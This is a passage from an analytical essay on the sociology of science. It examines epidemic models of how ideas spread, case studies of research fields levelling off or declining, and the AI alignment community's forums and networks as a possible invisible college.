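But this curve describes the number of adherents. If each adherent publishes at a steady rate, the logistic curve also describes the number of papers per year, not the cumulative total.

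Newcomers change the outcome too. Suppose 20% of everyone in the community, adherents or not, retires each year, and susceptible newcomers replace them. R₀ is still 3, but the idea never dies out, and the share of adherents settles at two-thirds of the community. We therefore cannot tell from R₀ whether a research area will decline unless we also know who enters it.

### Goffman's epidemics

In a 1964 *Nature* paper, William Goffman, an applied mathematician in Cleveland, and his medical colleague Vaun Newill presented an epidemic theory of how ideas spread. *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (Goffman and Newill, 1967) extended the theory to any process in which information passes through a population.

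In *Epidemics and Rumours*, the statisticians Daley and Kendall replied to the *Nature* article that models of rumours can behave differently from models of epidemics, even though the mathematics is similar. In their own model, people stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it. If every such meeting makes the spreaders involved stop, the rumour reaches about 80% of a large population however quickly people pass it on, so there is no threshold like the one in the SIR model. Researchers might stop spreading an idea for this reason or, as in the SIR model, regardless of whom they meet, and the forecast depends on which it is.

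In 1966 Goffman applied his theory to research on mast cells, which take part in allergic reactions. According to *Remembering William Goffman* (Harmon, 2008), Goffman's later study with Kenneth Warren found that the average number of papers per author in this literature did not vary significantly between five-year periods over eight decades. If that holds elsewhere, a forecast of the number of authors can also be used to forecast the number of papers.

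In *A mathematical method for analyzing the growth of a scientific discipline*, Goffman (1971) studied symbolic logic from 1847 to 1962. He used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each future state depends only on the present one. A researcher who was susceptible, active or removed in one year had fixed chances of being in each of those states the next year. Goffman did not expect people who had left a topic to return.

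Both assumptions are doubtful for researchers. In a chain with only these three states, someone who has worked on a topic for ten years is as likely to leave as someone who started last year. But Price and Gürsey found that most authors are transient, while a minority stay for a long time. People also return to old topics, which an epidemic model can allow for by moving former adherents back into the susceptible group.

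*Regularity and irregularity in the development of scientific disciplines* (Wagner-Döbler and Berg, 1994) tested Goffman's model on about 15,000 authors and 50,000 publications in mathematical logic from 1874 onwards. Wagner-Döbler and Berg used the model to forecast the growth of several areas of logic whose later history they already knew. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to past data, and the results made them doubt that Goffman's version of the theory applies to scientific literatures. They also found that areas of logic grew in all kinds of patterns.

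### Feynman diagrams in three countries

The record is much fuller for Feynman diagrams, drawings of particle interactions that help physicists organize long calculations. Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced them in the late 1940s. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959. They went through the journals page by page because many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and others used the diagrams without citing either.

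They fitted the SIR model and two extensions. The SEI model has no removed group but adds exposed researchers (E), who have met the idea and are still learning it. The SEIZ model also adds skeptics (Z), who have rejected the idea and can persuade others to do the same. All three models allow newcomers to enter. The table shows their average estimates of the reproduction number.

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
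|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| SEI | 23 | 105 | 56 |
| SEIZ | 15 | 65 | 25 |

All three models fitted the Soviet data about equally well, missing the observed number of authors by an average of 1.4 or 1.5. Yet their Soviet reproduction numbers range from 6 to 56, so a close fit does not determine this number. For the United States, however, the extra groups reduced the average error from 2.8 authors to 1.5.

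The estimates are large mainly because adherents in the models can pass on the idea for so long. In the best-fitting SIR model for the United States, each adherent recruits about 0.53 people a year for 22 years, or 12 people in all. But the data cover only six years, and Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot give a confident estimate of how long adherents keep recruiting. They also note that both Feynman and Dyson had moved to other subjects by 1953.

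The SEIZ model has 12 adjustable parameters, and the modellers restricted each to a plausible range. In the best fit for the United States, at least five were at or very near the edge of their range. One of these was the rate at which people leave, which was at its lowest permitted value, 2.5% a year. A different limit could have produced a different reproduction number.

Bettencourt and colleagues also found equally good fits whether adherents or skeptics eventually won, so the data could not show which outcome to expect. They reported only the fits in which adherents won, because they knew that the diagrams had been adopted.

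#### What the letters and interviews add

In all three models, the reproduction number was highest in Japan. Two historical developments may explain this. Japanese physicists founded an Elementary Particle Theory Group in 1948, which circulated an informal newsletter and preprints, and the rapid expansion of the universities allowed young physicists to move around the country. In the Soviet Union, the Cold War cut off informal contact with American physicists just before the diagrams appeared. Adoption there reached a comparable rate only after longer visits began in 1955.

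Another difference, besides contact, was that the leading Soviet theorist, Lev Landau, disliked the diagrams. He refused to have them discussed in his seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

David Kaiser, a historian of physics and one of the modellers, had used letters, lecture notes and interviews to trace who learned Feynman diagrams from whom. Almost every adopter had dealt repeatedly with other users before publishing work that used the diagrams. In all three countries, he and his colleagues knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the method well enough from texts alone. Collins found much the same with the laser, even though Feynman diagrams, unlike lasers, need only pencil and paper. Kaiser's evidence supports Crane's view that ideas spread through contact better than any of the fitted curves do, because it identifies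 the contacts.

### Six more fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, applied a similar model to the number of authors in six fields, which they found through keyword and citation searches. The model includes both an exposed and a removed group. The table gives the estimated reproduction numbers and the average learning and active periods, calculated from the estimated rates.

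| Field | Learning period (years) | Active period (years) | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation (rapid expansion of the early universe) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings (hypothetical defects in the early universe) | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
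| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The learning periods are plausible for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but the reproduction numbers are harder to believe. Inflation and cosmic strings were rival theories that attracted similar physicists, and about 15% of the authors in the two fields had published on both. Yet an adherent of inflation supposedly recruited 25 times as many people as an adherent of cosmic strings.

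The likely reason is that the total number of authors on inflation grew almost linearly for more than 20 years. The model could match this growth by letting the pool of susceptible physicists grow by 7% a year, and the contact rate then had little effect on the fit. A reproduction number of 64 is therefore not a reliable measure of how persuasive physicists found inflation.

For quantum computing, the modellers added a pool of recruits that began to grow in 1990. They said that more learning stages or a changing contact rate might also have worked. The model predicted some saturation in this field within five to ten years, and in carbon nanotubes over roughly the next decade. Both periods have passed, so anyone could check the forecasts by repeating the original searches.

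Bettencourt and colleagues also compared the numbers of new papers and new authors each year. When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers grew by a factor of about 2.5 in carbon nanotube research but only 1.7 in prion research. The steady ratio of papers to authors that Goffman and Warren found for mast cells therefore does not hold in every field, and an accurate forecast of authors could still give a poor forecast of papers.

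### When separate collaborations join

Counts of authors do not show whether the authors work together. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur therefore mapped co-authorship in eight fields, from their beginnings to maturity, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*. A young field usually consists of small, separate groups of co-authors. As people from different groups write papers together, the groups merge, until most of the authors belong to a single large connected group.

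Suppose A and B write a paper together, as do C and D. If B and C then write one, a chain of co-authors connects all four. In a growing network, a few such papers can join large clusters quite suddenly, a change physicists call percolation.

Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, give the number of authors at which separate collaborations joined in seven fields. It was between 60 and 178 in prions, string theory, inflation, quantum computing and cosmic strings, but more than 5,000 in sustainability science and nanotechnology. The smaller numbers are close to Price's hundred, but a field can grow far beyond that before its collaborations join.

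In these fields, links increased faster than authors. When the number of authors in nanotechnology doubled, the number of links rose about 2.6-fold, so the average author had 28% more links. Cold fusion was the exception among the fields studied, with links increasing only in proportion to authors.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, argue that collaborations join together in the same mathematical way across different fields. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) supports the basic finding with more than 189,000 articles, divided into many fields of different sizes, and confirms it in a separate collection.

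Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that a field forms at this point because its researchers now share enough questions and methods to work together. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence. In a network whose links form at random, a large component appears once people average more than one link each. The seven fields averaged between 1.2 and 4 links per author when their networks joined up. Any field whose authors keep finding new co-authors may eventually pass this point, whether or not they share questions and methods.

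Whether a field's collaborations have joined together also does not determine how the field grows. Inflation's collaborations had joined by the time it had 121 authors, yet the number of authors kept growing almost linearly. This counts against Crane's claim that contact produces a logistic curve, and it means that linear growth does not reliably show that researchers work in isolation.

### Departments with more influence

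The SIR equations assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This was far from true of the rural sociologists Crane studied, because so many of their ties ran to a few productive people. An idea that starts with one of those people should spread further than the same idea from a transient author.

In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied a similar imbalance between computer science departments. They had records of 5,032 academics at all 205 doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada. Only 18 of these departments had trained half of the academics.

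Morgan and colleagues first checked whether new staff bring ideas with them. For five topics, they used the titles of about 200,000 papers to find the first person in each department to work on the topic. If that person was a new arrival who already worked on it, they counted the adoption as due to hiring. By this measure, hiring accounted for 88 of the 241 adoptions, or 37%.

Some new staff would bring a topic with them by chance, so the researchers compared the results with those they got after shuffling the titles at random among the papers. In mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, hiring accounted for 48% of adoptions, compared with 21% expected by chance. Hiring also accounted for significantly more adoptions than expected in three other topics, but not in deep learning, where the figures were 35% and 34%. Deep learning may have been so popular that departments took it up regardless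 of whom they hired.

They then simulated how ideas would spread if each department that adopted one had a single chance to pass it along each hiring link. Ideas from prestigious departments spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an idea from the top tenth of departments with a 5% chance of crossing each link spreads about as far as one from the fifth tenth with a 33% chance. An idea from the ninth tenth could not spread as far, because it would need a chance above 100%.

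The advantage was largest for weaker ideas, while very good ideas spread widely from most departments. Letting ideas jump between unconnected departments helped the least prestigious ones only a little.

Morgan and colleagues observed that hiring carries ideas, but only simulated the advantage of prestige. In their simulation, good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere, and other routes, such as conferences and papers, play only a small, random role. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the real advantage may be larger, because readers tend to rate work from prestigious institutions more highly. But if public preprints or forums carry most ideas, hiring links could matter much less than they do in the simulation.

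### How far the analogy holds

People try to avoid diseases, but they seek out useful ideas. They travel to learn them, write them down and teach them to students. Bettencourt and colleagues accept this difference and argue that the models can allow for it through higher contact rates and longer active periods. The models can also include people who choose a rival idea, which has the same mathematical effect as vaccination because it leaves fewer people susceptible. With a reproduction number of 3, an idea cannot take off if more than two-thirds of a closed population has already committed to a rival.

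Learning is harder to model. The exposed group was meant to represent it, but the SEI model gave learning periods of only five to eight months in Japan and the Soviet Union, where most of the authors were graduate students who had trained for years. The modellers tried to correct this in the SEIZ model by letting further contact with users speed up learning. Such contact seemed important for Feynman diagrams but made almost no difference in most of the six later fields. The modellers concluded that either repeated contact had not been essential in those fields or they needed another way to represent it.

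Dodds and Watts, in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, offer one alternative, in which people remember earlier exposures. Suppose a researcher takes up an idea only after hearing it from two colleagues. If 1% of all researchers are adherents, the chance that two randomly chosen colleagues are both adherents is 1 in 10,000. In a group where 30% are adherents, the chance is about 9%. Such an idea could hardly get started in a large, well-mixed population, but it could in a close group, which would give invisible colleges a role they don't have in the SIR model.

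Ideas also change as they spread. By the late 1950s, physicists were using Feynman diagrams to study solids as well as particles. Whether adoption seems to level off therefore depends on which uses an investigator counts. Gilbert and Woolgar raised this boundary problem, and choosing different epidemic equations does not solve it.

The most serious difficulty is that an S-curve can appear without any contagion. Research on H5N1 began in earnest after the first human cases in 1997 and expanded with later outbreaks. If the outbreaks and the money that followed them attracted each researcher independently, the number of authors could rise and level off even if none had influenced another. An epidemic model might still fit the curve and yield a reproduction number.

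Bettencourt and colleagues recognize that a field can grow both because new people enter the pool of potential recruits and because adherents persuade people already in it. They propose using doctoral and publication records to measure how long researchers spend learning a field and how long they stay active in it. Fixing those values before fitting the curve would leave fewer parameters that could be adjusted to match any given field's growth.

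## Why research areas level off and decline

In the SIR model, adherents drop an idea at a fixed rate, but the equations don't include a reason, and sociologists and historians have proposed several. Some research areas end for an obvious reason, as N-ray research did when N-rays turned out not to exist. For other areas, each proposed explanation predicts something in addition to a flatter growth curve.

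| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The good problems run out | New ideas per paper fall before the number of authors does | The papers themselves |
| Agreement makes the work less rewarding | Disputes settle, then people leave for newer areas | The papers, and what the leavers published next |
| Sponsors lose interest | Output falls after the money does, in every area with the same sponsor | Budgets and grants |
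| Students stop coming | Decline follows retirements and differs between countries | Doctoral records and biographies |
| Other areas absorb the work | A narrow count of papers falls while a broad one does not | Counts under several definitions |
| Size crowds out new ideas | The same papers stay the most cited as output grows | Citations year by year |
| Leading figures keep others out | Outsiders enter when a leader dies or leaves | Career records |

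A research area has levelled off when its researchers publish the same number of papers every year, and is in decline when they publish fewer each year.

### When the good problems run out

The best evidence that problems run out comes from Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer's 1969 study of an area of sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5% of the eventual authors had published, and the other two-thirds appeared as the remaining 95% arrived. Each 1% of authors therefore accounted for about 6.7% of the innovations in the early stage and 0.7% afterwards, a drop of about nine-tenths.

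A limited stock of ideas could produce such a drop. Suppose an area contains 100 possible ideas and each paper hits on one at random, whether or not someone has already had it. The first 40 papers yield about 33 new ideas, the next 40 yield 22, and the 40 after that yield 15. Thirty ideas are still undiscovered, but seven papers in ten now repeat an old one, so an ambitious researcher has reason to look elsewhere.

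The count of innovations is weaker evidence than it looks that the good problems had run out, because almost anything the first people in an area do is new. Later authors may have been testing the early ideas, which is useful work even though it adds few innovations. To show that the good problems had run out, someone would have to judge the problems that remained.

Michael Mulkay, Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar offered a different explanation in 1975, which divides the development of a research area into three phases. In the first, researchers pursue loosely defined problems and hardly communicate. In the second, communication improves, the network grows quickly, and its members negotiate a consensus, over which the scientific elite has the most influence. As they reach agreement, the area yields fewer interesting results, and because the network is now large, each member has fewer career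 opportunities. In the last phase, the network breaks up and people move to newer areas.

In Crane's scheme, growth slows as anomalous results begin to appear and controversy increases, but Mulkay and his colleagues expected agreement at about the same point. Both accounts produce an S-shaped curve, so plotting the number of papers cannot show which is right, though reading the papers might. If Mulkay and his colleagues are right, researchers who leave the area should also start publishing elsewhere, whereas people who simply lose interest in research would not.

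### Diffusion research and its sponsors

The area of rural sociology that Crane studied is a good test because someone who worked in it later explained why it declined. Valente and Rogers (1995), in *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm*, give two reasons why rural sociologists lost interest in how farm innovations spread. American farms were producing too much, which reduced support for research on getting farmers to adopt new methods, and researchers had answered most of the interesting questions.

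The first reason is plausible because the sponsors had a practical use for the work. In *Who Killed Rural Sociology?* (2010), William Friedland quotes Rogers's 1962 statement that state agricultural experiment stations and the US Department of Agriculture had financed most of the studies. Administrators wanted to know how to spread the technology their scientists developed. They would have less need to know how to spread a higher-yielding seed if there was already a grain surplus.

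But the area's output in its main journal had not fallen by the mid-1970s. Friedland, who wrote his article in 1979 and published it three decades later, reproduces another team's count of articles in *Rural Sociology*. The last column below is the team's percentage multiplied by the number of articles in each period.

| Period | All articles | Share on diffusion | Articles on diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
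| 1936–1945 | 358 | 0.4% | about 1 |
| 1946–1955 | 339 | 4.7% | about 16 |
| 1956–1965 | 328 | 7.0% | about 23 |
| 1966–1976 | 314 | 7.0% | about 22 |

This is a plateau, and a running total would have risen in nearly a straight line over the last two periods. The journal's index shows a similar pattern, with 51 entries on adoption and diffusion from 1956 to 1965 and 47 in the next ten years. Rural sociologists may still have been losing interest, because articles appear some years after the research they report, and a journal with limited space can fill it even when fewer articles are available. But publication did not suddenly collapse when support weakened.

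The second reason is harder to accept as it stands. A bulletin by Coughenour, Bohlen and other members of a committee of rural sociologists that studied the diffusion of farm practices has chapters on the research still needed on models of adoption and on personal influence. Rogers himself wrote a chapter for it. Researchers rarely say that their subject needs no more research, so these chapters are only modest evidence that good questions remained.

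Friedland gives a better reason for doubt. He points out that diffusion research had never developed studies of the social forces that produce particular innovations, or of what happens to a community after it adopts them. The experiment stations had little use for either. Rural sociologists had thus largely answered the questions their sponsors asked, so the two reasons Valente and Rogers give are not independent. A research area can run out of problems that sponsors will fund while many others remain unsolved.

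Sponsors can also discourage a topic directly. In the 1940s, the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt found that California communities with small landholdings had a richer social life than those with large ones. The Department of Agriculture, which had supported him, stopped the research, and he went to work in Africa. Articles on farm labour in *Rural Sociology* fell from 6.6% of the total in 1936–1945 to 1.0% in 1966–1976. Friedland thought such pressure helped steer rural sociologists away from these topics. But he considered the destruction of rural society perhaps the most pervasive influence on the field, and we cannot tell from his cases how much each contributed.

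If sponsors' priorities drive a research area, the area should revive when sponsors take on a new problem that its methods can help with. Diffusion research has at least partly revived. *The adoption of agricultural conservation technologies* (1987), in the same journal, applied it to farming methods that protect the soil and argued that economic and diffusion explanations complement each other. J. Gordon Arbuckle, an Iowa State University sociologist who studies the adoption of conservation practices, is quoted in the university's *Changing How We Understand Change* as saying that much of this work is rooted in the older tradition.

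By then, most diffusion research was being done outside rural sociology. According to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, rural sociologists had carried out 791 of the 3,085 diffusion studies completed by 1981, or about 26%. Here too, whether the area levelled off depends on how its boundary is drawn. Diffusion research had levelled off in rural sociology's main journal, but other disciplines had taken it over and expanded it.

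### Invariant theory and its missing students

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the coordinates change. In the expression ax² + bx + c, replacing x with x + 1 changes b to 2a + b and c to a + b + c. But

(2a + b)² − 4a(a + b + c) = b² − 4ac,

so b² − 4ac is an invariant. Nineteenth-century mathematicians calculated long lists of these for more complicated expressions. Around 1890, David Hilbert proved that in each of the cases they cared about, a finite number of basic invariants is enough to build all the others. Histories of mathematics often say that this killed the subject by solving its central problem.

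The sociologist Charles Fisher doubted that a theorem could end a research area. In *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), he compared the careers of specialists in invariant theory in Britain, the United States and Germany. He argued that groups of mathematicians disagree about whether a theory is too computational or no longer important, and that the argument ends only when one of the groups disappears. A group survives if it trains successors. Fisher noted that scientists seldom think about this unless their specialty is rising, declining or under attack.

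A research area can survive the loss of its central problem. David Hilbert and his students wanted to prove that mathematics is consistent and complete, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that they could not. This removed the main purpose of their research, but they continued to work on mathematical logic because it still had plenty of other questions.

The dates also fit Fisher's view better than the usual story. His British specialists included Herbert Turnbull, who was born in 1885 and so took up invariants long after Hilbert's theorem. Fisher suggested one reason such specialists might have had few successors. A new professor of physics is likely to work on something close to what the previous one did, but a new professor of mathematics may have entirely different interests, so a mathematical specialty can disappear from a university when one person retires.

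Still, the two explanations are hard to separate. Students may avoid a subject because their professors no longer teach it, or because they have heard that its best problems are solved. Comparing countries helps separate them, since every country had access to the same theorem but not to the same teachers.

### Finite groups after the classification

When Crane surveyed finite-group theory, the field was heading towards a goal that most of its leading researchers shared, a complete list of the finite simple groups. These are the building blocks of finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finding them all. In the early 1980s, he announced that the list was complete, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof ran to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred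 people.

Few research areas have had as clear an ending as finite groups, so if exhaustion explains decline, they should show it better than almost any other case. To some extent they do. Many specialists moved to other problems after the proof was announced, and students had little reason to spend years learning techniques for proving a theorem that was already proved.

However, the proof was not finished. A long manuscript on one of the cases, the quasithin groups, was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the first full treatment, of more than 1,200 pages, only in 2004. For about twenty years, people left an area whose central problem was officially solved, although the proof still had a large gap. Researchers can leave an area because of what they believe about its remaining problems, whether or not they are right.

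The departures also raised the fear that the people who understood the original arguments would retire before anyone else had learned them. Collins's laser builders faced a similar problem, since understanding a proof spread over hundreds of articles also depends on knowing which parts matter and where to find them. Partly because of this fear, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to write out a simpler and more complete proof. They published the first volume in 1994, and further volumes were still appearing in the 2020s.

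The list of simple groups became a tool for other mathematicians. To prove something about all finite groups, they can often reduce it to a question about simple groups and check the families one by one. In the early 1970s, John McKay conjectured that certain representations of a group (ways of writing it as matrices) can be counted using a smaller group inside it. Three mathematicians reduced the conjecture to a question about simple groups in 2007, and in 2023 Marc Cabanes and Britta Späth announced that they had settled the remaining cases.

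The effort to classify simple groups shrank, while the study of finite groups carried on with a powerful new result. The slowdown came with agreement more than with crisis, which fits Mulkay and his colleagues' explanation better than Crane's. The explanations also seem to describe successive events in this case. People believed the main problem was solved, so fewer students came, and the remaining researchers worked more and more on applications.

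### Crowded fields and dominant scientists

An area can also stop producing new ideas while still producing papers. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that this happens when fields grow very large. Readers who face too many papers to consider each on its merits fall back on well-known work, so the same papers remain the most cited and new ones have trouble gaining attention.

This explanation predicts that stagnation is worst where output is highest, which is the opposite of a shrinking literature. It may be compatible with the apparently conflicting finding of Larivière and his colleagues that citations have become less concentrated. They measured how widely citations to new papers are spread during the first couple of years after publication, and the most famous older papers could stay at the top while that spread increased.

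In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues tested the influence of leading scientists with a kind of natural experiment. They compared narrow fields in the life sciences in which a star researcher had died young with fields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers.

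The result complicates Crane's picture of a social circle, in which many members lose their connection to an area when a central figure leaves. The collaborators do seem to have lost their connection, but others took their place. The result is good evidence that a leader's presence keeps people away, because the timing of an early death has little to do with how promising the field is. It is less certain that stars actively keep outsiders out, since a newcomer might prefer not to compete with someone who has a large laboratory and a twenty-year lead.

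### The rise and fall of 72 fields

The cases so far are individual histories. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a common pattern in about 1.46 million papers that researchers had posted to arXiv, a large preprint server, by 2018. Authors label their papers with subject tags, and the study treated each of 175 tags as a field. For every year, it calculated the field's share of all papers on the server and fitted a Gumbel curve:

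G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z − e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year its share peaks, and β sets the width of the curve. The curve rises steeply and falls more slowly. Its running total is e^(−e^(−z)), a Gompertz curve, so more of the total comes after the peak than before it.

Singh and colleagues report that the Gumbel curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields they selected from an original 175. Each selected field had at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it. These criteria excluded fields that were still rising or had risen twice. Because every field in the sample had to rise and fall, the study is evidence about the shape of the curve but not about how many fields decline.

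#### A falling share is not a falling output

The total number of papers on the server doubled about every six years. If a field published 100 of 10,000 papers in one year and 150 of 20,000 six years later, its share fell from 1% to 0.75% although its output grew by half.

We can work out when the number of papers would peak if the share followed the Gumbel curve exactly. The server grew at a continuous rate of g = ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 a year, and the field's output stops growing when

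e^(−z) = 1 − gβ.

For a field with β = 5 years, this happens a little over four years after its share peaks. If β is more than about 8.7 years, the right-hand side is negative and the equation has no solution, so the field's output never falls, even though its share shrinks towards zero.

Using shares also hides the logistic plateau. Suppose a field's yearly output follows a logistic curve and settles at 1,000 papers a year. Its share of a server that doubles every six years would rise, peak, and then halve every six years, much like the share of a declining field. The study therefore cannot show whether fields shrink, as Crane's last stage requires, or stop growing while the server expands into other subjects.

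#### Who works in a field at each stage

Singh and colleagues divided each curve into five stages, with boundaries at 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of its total. They took this division from research on the diffusion of innovations, where Rogers had used it to sort people by how early they adopt something. The table compares the first and last stages.

| Average | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
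| Subject tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author works in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers an author posts in total | 55 | 27 |
| Share of an author's papers already posted | 8% | 60% |

Early papers also combined more distant subjects. Papers from the first stage were the most disruptive, meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the work they were based on. Papers from the second stage received the most citations.

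Small groups from several disciplines introduce a field's new ideas, and by the end of its growth larger teams of specialists, well into their careers, are building on them. This pattern fits both exhaustion and failed recruitment, but much of it could be due to when the papers were published. Teams have grown in science generally, so a field's later papers would have more authors even if its stage made no difference. The study compared its results with a random shuffle of stages among each field's papers, which does not remove such a trend.

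The career figures have a similar problem. The study measured careers by papers on the server, which opened in 1991, so a physicist with twenty years' experience who posted a first preprint in 1992 would count as a beginner. Someone who started posting in 1992 also had until 2018 to reach 55 papers. The career data cover only authors with an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012, so anyone who left research soon after the early 1990s is probably missing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is small and biased, and they do not claim that any of the differences cause decline.

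Even if researchers who publish late in an area's life are older, their age does not necessarily explain why new ideas run out. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026), a study of research on general relativity, cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications.

### What a publication curve can tell apart

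Counting papers per year can distinguish a plateau from a decline if the counts are absolute numbers, not shares. Counting under both a narrow definition (such as the diffusion of farm innovations) and a broad one (the diffusion of innovations in general) can also show whether an area has shrunk or its work has moved. If a sponsor cut its budget on a known date, a break at that time in the growth curves of all the areas it funded, and no others, would be good evidence that the cut was the cause.

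The remaining explanations can produce identical curves. Suppose two areas each have 100 active authors who publish one paper a year, and each has 80 authors a year later. In the first, 30 people left and 10 joined. In the second, 20 left and nobody joined. Annual output fell from 100 papers to 80 in both, although the first area has trouble keeping people and the second has trouble recruiting them.

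Author names would distinguish these two areas but wouldn't explain what happened in either. The 30 who left might have found the problems dull, lost their grants or followed a more exciting result into another area. An investigator could look up what they published next and compare the dates with grant records, but would still have to ask some of them why they left. Researchers seldom combine these kinds of evidence. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* points out that quantitative studies mostly follow either individual careers or whole fields, so they rarely show who moved away from a field and who stayed put while the field moved.

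## Whether the alignment community is an invisible college

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on the AI Alignment Forum that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The post included the disappointing results behind the decision. Alignment researchers sometimes explain publicly why they are dropping a problem, whereas Charles Fisher had to work out from mathematicians' careers why they stopped studying invariants.

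Such posts make the community's public exchanges unusually easy to study, but they don't show whom the team had talked to before it decided. An invisible college would operate mainly through those conversations.

### Where alignment researchers share their work

LessWrong is a public website for people who want to improve their reasoning, and alignment is only one of its subjects. Anyone can open an account, though moderators check newcomers' first posts. Users earn points, called karma, when other people vote for their posts and comments, and votes from people with more karma count for more.

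The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a separate site for researchers. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by August 2021. That is four or five comments per post, far more debate than the NIH's exchange groups produced.

Anyone could read the forum, but only 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Others could submit posts, which appeared on LessWrong while administrators took up to three days to accept or reject them. Members could also promote posts from LessWrong to the forum, although an administrator once listed only eight people who could move posts and said that everyone else could only suggest posts to move.

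Administrators usually waited until several members were excited about someone's work before admitting them, and a job in alignment research was not enough. One administrator told a new member that people generally got in by having comments promoted from LessWrong, by having a name he already recognized, or by coming to the right event. The ability to post freely on a public website therefore depended partly on reputation and personal contact.

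Researchers also publish preprints, posts on their employers' websites and papers at the main machine learning conferences, so the literature has become mixed. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, includes at least four items from Anthropic's alignment website, a post from the blog of Redwood Research (a non-profit laboratory), a personal newsletter and a short entry on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

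Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers cite forum posts. Searching reference lists for the forums' web addresses would be simple, but the count would be too low because once an author has turned a post into a paper, other researchers usually cite the paper.

Much of the remaining exchange is private. Researchers share drafts as online documents, talk in chat groups and meet at retreats. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London house people from several organizations. MATS, a mentoring programme based in the same two cities, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. These arrangements closely resemble the circuit of visits and summer schools that Price described, but they leave few public records.

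The fullest study of the public channels is *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), which collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 arXiv papers and sorted them into five clusters. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Anyone can read the forum, but Kirchner and colleagues thought that researchers' preference for fast exchange across many media had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

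### Scattered members and early exchange

The first condition for an invisible college is that its members work in different places. The forum's FAQ names seven organizations that supported alignment research in 2021. Five were in the San Francisco Bay Area, one in London, and one, which has since closed, in Oxford. The community was thus concentrated in two distant regions.

This only partly satisfies the condition. Two researchers in Berkeley may exchange drafts because they share an office, as members of an ordinary department do. The list is also weak evidence because it includes only the locations of organizations, not how many people worked at each or who talked to whom.

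There is much better evidence that researchers share work informally before publication. In August 2022, for example, Neel Nanda posted an analysis of how a small neural network learns a kind of addition. His paper with several colleagues on the same work appeared on arXiv the following January. The forum's FAQ encourages this kind of sharing by welcoming any thought a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the same laboratory.

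An exchange can be public and still be part of an invisible college. Price's scientists did not circulate their drafts to keep their work secret, and a forum post can serve the same purpose as those drafts.

Many forum posts end by thanking people who commented on a draft. An investigator could use these acknowledgments to map who sees work early. The map would be incomplete, because authors forget people and some readers prefer not to be named. It would still be closer to Crane's questionnaire than a list of co-authors is.

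### Whether a core links the rest

The forum's administrators chose to keep it small, so its 50 to 100 members do not confirm Price's estimate that an invisible college has about a hundred members. Kirchner and colleagues identified six especially prolific authors, but a few authors write much of the literature in nearly every field, whether or not they are in contact.

A map of collaboration is more useful. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) built one to measure how often researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690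 authors.

They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the other list, and as mixed otherwise. They classed each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

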